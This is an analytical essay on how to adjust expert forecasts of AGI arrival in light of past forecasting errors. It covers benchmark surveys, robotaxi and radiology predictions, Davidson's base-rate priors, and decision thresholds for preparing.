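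One panellist's written reasons include a clear modern counterpart to Rutherford's "moonshine", a June 2025 statement by the president of the Clay Institute that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about these problems. OpenAI solved one fifteen months later. The president had relevant expertise and spoke publicly, whereas Wilbur Wright made his fifty-year prediction in private.

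Others cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half, or by July 2026. His date was off by only about two months, though a rival company was first to a solution. Many panellists had discounted his statement because company leaders have reasons to exaggerate. That is usually sensible, but he also had information they lacked.

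### Milestones from the surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about particular tasks as well as about human-level AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* covers 39 of these tasks. It counts a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, even if none tries. In 2023 the combined forecast gave 33 of the tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years.

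The six that researchers expected to take longer included solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without human help. The survey's chart places this later than machines doing *every* task better than human workers, which researchers gave a 50% chance of happening by 2047. The order isn't necessarily inconsistent, because no human worker had solved those problems either. Alpöge's guidance means the Riemann proof doesn't strictly qualify, but the OpenAI model's proof of the weaker version probably does. If so, AI passed this milestone more than twenty years before the date researchers forecast.

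Another of the six was to routinely and independently think up and prove theorems good enough for top journals. AI has clearly done the proving. It is less clear whether AI can choose worthwhile theorems and explain them, so this forecast isn't settled.

Researchers did much better on programming. In 2023 they gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a website that handles payments, or improve an existing language model by further training, without human help. Models now complete some software tasks that take people many hours, so both are very likely feasible already. The forecasts may be too late by a year or two, but not by decades.

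The surveys also suggest that some earlier forecasts were too optimistic. Of 18 tasks that AI Impacts first asked about in 2016, researchers in subsequent surveys gave later dates for 15. They also moved the date for automating truck driving later, but moved the date for automating AI research earlier. Revised forecasts alone can't establish that the original ones were wrong. AI Impacts kept asking about tasks even if AI could arguably already do them, and respondents who set a higher standard for success would give later dates without thinking that progress had slowed.

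### Self-driving cars and radiologists

The best-known recent forecasts that proved premature are about jobs and vehicles. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. At the end of 2024, driverless cars provided only about 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States, according to an estimate given to the LEAP panel. The estimate counted only Waymo's cars.

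The panel's own forecasts for robotaxis may also be too optimistic. Reynolds reports that the median expert expected them to provide 7.3% of trips in 2027, which would require their share to triple every year. Mayland assumed it would double each year, which gives 2.2%. He compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because companies must build cars and satisfy regulators in one city after another. The forecasts for 2030 are much closer, at 20% for the median expert and 17.3% for Mayland.

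At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. He was forecasting performance and giving advice about the workforce, but his remark is usually quoted as a prediction that radiologists' jobs would disappear.

Hinton's advice was bad, since hospitals still employed radiologists in 2021 and still do. His forecast is harder to score, because AI can match specialists on some kinds of scan but can't do everything a radiologist does, such as carrying out procedures and advising other doctors. He mistakenly assumed that because AI was acquiring one of the job's skills, it would replace the job. He was also very confident, so this is a fair example of an eminent AI researcher being wrong about timing, though not a good example of one misjudging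 what AI could learn to do.

### Capability too late, deployment too early?

Forecasters may tend to predict that AI will gain capabilities later than it does and be put to use sooner than it is. Epoch AI quotes a similar observation by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who said that models become impressive as fast as people with short AGI timelines predict, but become useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Mathematics and programming fit the pattern of capabilities arriving early, and robotaxis and radiology fit the pattern of use arriving late.

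But revenue, one of the best measures of how much people use AI, doesn't fit this pattern. Even a group of enthusiasts expected only about half of what the companies were earning by the end of 2025. The *AI 2027* curve doesn't fit either, because it overestimated a capability. Self-driving cars were late partly because the technology wasn't ready. A car that can handle most situations still needs a driver for the rest, so Musk's forecast was wrong about capability as well as deployment.

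The kind of work involved may explain the errors. AI has progressed faster than forecast most clearly in work that is done entirely on a computer and has answers that are easy to check, such as mathematics and much of programming. It has progressed more slowly than forecast where mistakes have serious consequences and the work depends on physical equipment or other people. Revenue fits this explanation, since companies can sell a chatbot or a programming tool without building a fleet of cars. But it is easy to find a rule that fits a dozen known results, so this one needs testing on forecasts that are still open, such as those for robotaxis.

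The direction of the error also depends on who makes the forecast. The superforecasters of 2022 made forecasts of benchmark results that were far too low, while Epoch's enthusiasts were about right on several benchmarks three years later. The two groups answered different questions over different periods, so this doesn't prove that the enthusiasts were more skilled. Still, the tournament alone doesn't support the general conclusion that experts underestimate AI.

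### From benchmarks to AGI dates

Someone who forecasts benchmarks well doesn't necessarily know when AGI will arrive. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and views on the risks humanity faces by 2100. Epoch found something similar for views on when human-level AI would arrive. People who expected it by 2030 forecast the 2025 benchmarks slightly worse than people who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

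People can agree about benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expects AGI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. Much of their disagreement is over whether high scores bring AI close to replacing human workers, which another year of high scores won't settle.

Benchmark tasks also leave out much of what makes work difficult. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks can be scored automatically, involve no other people or AI systems, and rarely include penalties for mistakes. He thinks the results are almost no help in judging whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, since a model that can do long programming tasks is plainly more useful to a software company than one that can't. But Naam gives some evidence for a milder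 version of the objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data released by OpenAI and Google, he argues that the length of task AI can handle in real work at those companies is much shorter than the forecasts imply and has grown more slowly.

A faster pace of AI research matters more directly, because many forecasts of early AGI assume that AI will speed up its own development. METR spent more than two months inside Anthropic examining the pace of research there. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected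 a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

This is the strongest reason in the recent record to think that some AGI forecasts are too late, but METR's measure relies on tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

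How much a wrong benchmark forecast should change an expert's AGI forecast therefore depends on the expert's reasons for the AGI forecast. In the panel's survey on mathematics, one specialist wrote that current AI did not seem able to do creative mathematical work "at all". If that was the specialist's main reason for expecting AGI late, it no longer holds. An expert who expects AGI late because AI can't be trusted with a long project involving many people has much less reason to change their forecast, since nobody has yet given AI such a project to run.

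The 2022 tournament also included a question much closer to AGI itself, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by a likelihood ratio of nine, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.09, because both groups thought that outcome very likely.

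## Adjusting an expert forecast in the light of past errors

Someone who accepts that experts have made serious mistakes can adjust a current forecast in three ways. *Widening* the forecast spreads its probability over more years on both sides of the median. *Shifting* it moves the whole distribution earlier or later. *Giving it less weight* means averaging it with an estimate from another source. People who cite past failures seldom say which adjustment they mean, though the choice can affect whether the probability of AGI by a given date rises, falls or stays the same.

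The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel can serve as an example. Its experts' answers imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

### Giving the experts less weight

Suppose a reader who has studied past failures gives the panel's forecast of 20% a weight of 0.7 and another estimate a weight of 0.3. If the other estimate is 35%, the combined forecast is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 35%, or 24.5%. If it is 5%, the combined forecast is 15.5%. A reader who finds 35% and 5% equally plausible can average them to 20%, which leaves the panel's forecast unchanged.

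| Weight on the panel | Alternative of 5% | Alternative of 20% | Alternative of 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 15.5% | 20% | 24.5% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 20% | 27.5% |
| 0 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Distrust of experts is therefore no reason by itself to expect AGI soon. Readers who distrust the experts are left with whatever they would have believed without them. Someone who reads about Newcomb and Rutherford and concludes that AGI is near must have another reason to think so, and that reason needs as much checking as the experts' forecast.

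A 50% chance of AGI by 2039 is a bold forecast, two and a half times the panel's, so it is a poor default for readers with no other estimate. It also can't represent complete ignorance, because someone who has no idea about 2039 presumably has no idea about 2030 or 2060 either. Giving 50% for both of those years would mean that AGI has no chance of arriving between them.

Doubts about experts matter most when the experts' forecast is extreme. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe is giving its probability assuming that the expert's argument is sound. The theory, the model or the arithmetic could be wrong. If the chance of such a flaw is much larger than the calculated probability, the calculation is not very informative. Their test case is estimates of the risks from the Large Hadron Collider,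 a particle accelerator.

The same reasoning applies to dismissals of AGI. Suppose an expert argues that AGI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving within ten years. A listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and would put the chance of AGI in that period at 10% if it were. The listener's overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1.1%. This is eleven times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. The same doubts would lower a forecast of 20% only to 19%, but would lower a forecast of 99% to about 90%. The correction therefore reduces the confidence of anyone who is nearly certain, including those who expect AGI soon.

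The weight of 0.7 is invented, and a real one can't be derived from the historical record. Choosing a weight properly would require data on how accurate the experts and the alternative each were on the same questions over long periods, which hardly anyone has collected. A reader can at least try several weights and see whether the answer changes enough to matter.

### An alternative based on past research

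Base rates are one way to get an estimate that doesn't depend on AI experts' opinions. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) makes such an estimate using only the effort put into AI research and its lack of success so far, and explains how he chose the inputs.

Davidson started with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. If something has failed to happen in N trials, the rule gives it a 1 in (N + 2) chance of happening in the next one. After 64 years without AGI, this gave a 1 in 66 chance for the following year and about 20% by 2036. But the rule also implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is far too high for such an ambitious project. Davidson kept Laplace's method of lowering the estimate after each failure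 but replaced the initial 50% with a figure based on past research.

He thought the most informative cases were ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build. He listed 11, which took a median of 75 years. All of them had succeeded, so he also made a more cautious estimate of a 25% chance of success within a hundred years, which corresponds to a 1 in 300 chance in the first year. The rarity of inventions that transform work and society suggested a first-year chance below 1 in 130. Well-known mathematical conjectures, which he considered the least relevant cases, had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year. He chose roughly 1 in 300 for AGI and thought anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 was reasonable.

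This gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 when Davidson counted each year as one trial. He got higher estimates when he counted trials by the growth in research effort (8%) or computing power (15%), because both were increasing quickly. Combining the three methods, with some allowance for AGI being impossible, gave his central estimate of 8%. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%. He also calculated that his central estimate would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. It had not, so a reader who still accepted all his 2021 assumptions would have an alternative estimate close to the 5% in the table. *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* gives his central figure for 2050 as about 11%, compared with the panel's roughly 40%.

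The method also helps judge how much AI's long history of failure should lower a forecast. If the annual chance of success started at 1 in 300, seventy years of failure reduce it to 1 in 370, or by about a fifth. If it started at 1 in 100, they reduce it to 1 in 170, or by about two fifths. So seventy years of failure justify a moderately lower forecast. As Davidson notes, a very low one has to come from thinking, before the research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

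The main objection to using his figure as a rival to the experts' forecast is that he deliberately left out evidence about what AI can do, which he acknowledges some people will consider the best evidence available. He meant the figure as a starting point that other evidence could change, so simply averaging it with the panel's forecast wrongly treats it as a second opinion.

A better way to use it is to start from 5% and ask how much more likely AI's recent progress would be if AGI were coming by 2039 than if it weren't. A likelihood ratio of five would raise 5% to about 21%, almost exactly the panel's figure. The choice of ratio is a matter of judgement, but five doesn't seem too high given that AI systems write most of the leading laboratories' code and have solved famous problems in mathematics.

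Base rates can also go out of date. The figure for mathematical conjectures comes from a time when only humans were trying to prove them, and it would have been a poor guide to 2026. Another objection is that building AGI may take many steps, while the model assumes that success could come in any year. Davidson tried models with several steps and found that after a few decades their results were within a factor of two of his simpler model's, because nobody knows how many steps remain.

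A more worrying problem is that nobody seems to have tested Davidson's base-rate method, so readers who turn to it because experts have a poor record can't tell whether it does any better. Davidson wanted to apply it to the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, to see whether its probabilities would have been well calibrated, but he left this for future work.

### Widening the forecast

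A forecast needs a wider range if its author allowed for smaller errors than similar forecasters usually make. The panel's median forecast of 2050 would count as a success under Mullins's 30% rule if AGI arrived between 2043 and 2057.

We can estimate the panel's probability for this window from its quartiles. Assuming that AGI arrives this century, the experts give a 25% chance that it comes between 2039 and 2050, or about 2.3 percentage points a year, and another 25% chance that it comes between 2050 and 2065, or about 1.7 points a year. The window includes seven years from each period, which add up to about 28%. Including the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century reduces this to about 22%.

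In Mullins's sample, 37% of technology forecasts succeeded by this standard, but only 16% of the expert forecasts did, nearly all of them from the RAND study. If 16% is the right comparison, the panel is slightly overconfident, and a reader should stretch its distribution by a factor of about 1.4. That would move the quartiles from 2039 and 2065 to about 2035 and 2071. The chance of AGI by 2039 would rise from 20% to about 25%, and the chance by 2065 would fall from 60% to about 54%. If 37% is the right comparison, the panel's distribution is too wide, and a reader should narrow it.

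Neither change is safe, because the comparison is very rough. The 16% reflects essentially one study, and the 37% mostly reflects forecasts about familiar technologies. Mullins's team also had to use moderate or heavy interpretation to judge about 41% of the forecasts it checked. And a success rate across many subjects needn't match the probability that a careful person should give to one unusual invention arriving in a particular period.

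The sizes of past errors give another rough check. Among the 19 expert forecasts in Mullins's analysis that had come true, the median miss was ten years. The panel's quartiles imply that if AGI comes this century, there is an even chance it will arrive at least about 13 years before or after 2050. So the experts allowed for larger misses than were typical in that group. But this comparison leaves out the RAND forecasts that still hadn't come true, some of which will have missed by much more.

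Disagreement is another reason for a wide forecast. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that a narrow range of dates isn't reasonable when so many well-informed people disagree, because it leaves almost no chance that someone equally capable is closer to the truth. He suggests that combining the 2023 forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil is a reasonable option. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a good deal. The advice is sensible, but it is less convincing for a reader who can tell which of the three has the best evidence, since disagreement alone doesn't make forecasters equally reliable.

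Widening makes the most difference to forecasts that give a short range with great confidence. Ord quotes Dario Amodei, who said in early 2025 that AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". Mullins's results are a good reason to give the years after 2030 more probability than Amodei did, though they don't show that he will be wrong.

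### Shifting the forecast

Shifting an expert forecast is justified only if experts tend to err in a known direction, and a small change in which past cases a reader counts can change the shift a lot. The 19 expert forecasts that had come true did so about six years early on average. Moving the panel's distribution six years earlier would give a median of 2044 and raise the chance of AGI by 2039 from 20% to 31%. But a reader who looked only at the RAND forecasts that hadn't come true would move the distribution later.

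Recent underestimates of AI in mathematics and programming are a better reason to expect AGI earlier, but they don't show how much earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected AI to reach 80% success by 2030 on software tasks that take skilled people eight hours, while the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. If it happens in 2028, the median expert's forecast will have been two years too late on a horizon of about four years.

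If their forecast of AGI is also two years too late, the median should move from 2050 to 2048. If AGI takes half as long as they expect, as the software milestone did, the median should move to 2038. The ten-year difference comes entirely from assumptions about how errors on a benchmark carry over to AGI. Someone who thinks long software tasks are the main obstacle has reason to prefer the earlier date, while someone more concerned about work that depends on other people or is hard to check may have reason to leave the median almost unchanged.

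### Acting on a small chance

Adjusting a forecast matters in practice only if it changes what someone should do. *Failures in technology forecasting?* quotes Ord's warning not to bet our lives on confident dismissals. This advice about decisions can hold even if experts aren't often wrong, as long as being unprepared would be much worse than preparing unnecessarily.

Suppose that preparing for AGI costs $10 billion and would prevent $100 billion of harm if AGI arrives by 2039, but would be useless if it arrives later. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of AGI by 2039 is above 10%, which is the cost divided by the harm prevented. The panel's 20% and the adjusted figures of 15.5% and 24.5% are all above that threshold, so the reader needn't settle how far to trust the experts. If preparing could prevent $1 trillion of harm, the threshold would fall to 1%. The adjustment would affect the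 decision if preparing cost $20 billion and could prevent $100 billion of harm, because the threshold would then be 20%, which is between the two adjusted figures.

Preparing too early can also do harm. People who warn that AGI is close may lose credibility when it doesn't arrive, and plans designed around today's companies and governments may be useless later. Ord gives the example of US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. If powerful AI doesn't arrive until 2035, China may by then have had 13 years to build up its own chip industry in response. If a false alarm cost an extra $5 billion in the first example, the break-even chance would rise from 10% to about 14%, and a reader with an estimate of 15.5% would have only a weak case for acting. If the preparations also had only an even chance of working, the break-even chance would rise to about 27%, and none of the three estimates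 would justify them.

Governments can't always avoid this choice by waiting for better evidence. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the effects of powerful AI are arriving, when there will be time only for crude responses. That is a strong argument for starting work that takes years, such as a treaty or a new research field, but a much weaker one for measures that a government could design now and put into force within months.

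Ord thinks governments are doing too little to prepare for early AGI, but that people already working on the dangers of AI may be neglecting projects that take longer. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect loses only about a fifth of its expected value. In the interview that Wiblin summarises, he says that even a loss of half would be acceptable for a project with ten times the impact of the alternatives. He also warns against choosing a plan mainly to avoid regret, because someone whose long project becomes obsolete may feel foolish without having made a bad decision.

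The argument from high stakes also has a limit, because if the imagined harm is large enough, almost any probability will seem to justify almost any expense. Anyone who relies on a small probability therefore needs good evidence about how bad the outcome would be and whether the proposed preparations would help.

### Common mistakes

- Counting the same failure more than once. Ord, Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell all tell the story of Fermi's "remote possibility", but a reader who meets it in all three has learned of one case. Suppose the case is twice as likely if experts are unreliable as if they are reliable. A reader who starts at 50% should move to 67% confidence that they are unreliable. Counting the case three times would wrongly give 89%.
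- Making two adjustments for the same reason. A reader might widen the panel's forecast because of the RAND results, which raises the chance of AGI by 2039 to 25%, and then use the same results to justify giving 30% of the weight to an alternative of 35%. That produces 28%, but the second step needs evidence of its own.
- Correcting for something the experts have already considered. Many panellists probably know about the Wright brothers and the AI winters, and their wide range of dates may partly reflect that.
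- Using a success rate as a weight. The 37% success rate for old technology forecasts doesn't mean that a reader should believe today's experts 37% of the time. It measures how often a single date was close enough.
- Averaging forecasts of different things. Davidson's AGI must cost no more than a human worker, while the panel's may cost five times as much, so some of the gap between their figures could come from the definitions.
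- Discounting only unwelcome forecasts. Someone who gives the panel less weight because experts have been wrong about dates should do the same to Kokotajlo and the leaders of AI companies.
- Treating uncertainty as permission to choose a convenient date. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't because the experts also think that is possible.
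- Taking the decimals seriously. Davidson considers anything beyond the first significant figure of his results meaningless, and the same goes for the 24.5% calculated above. "Roughly a quarter" is as much as the inputs can support.
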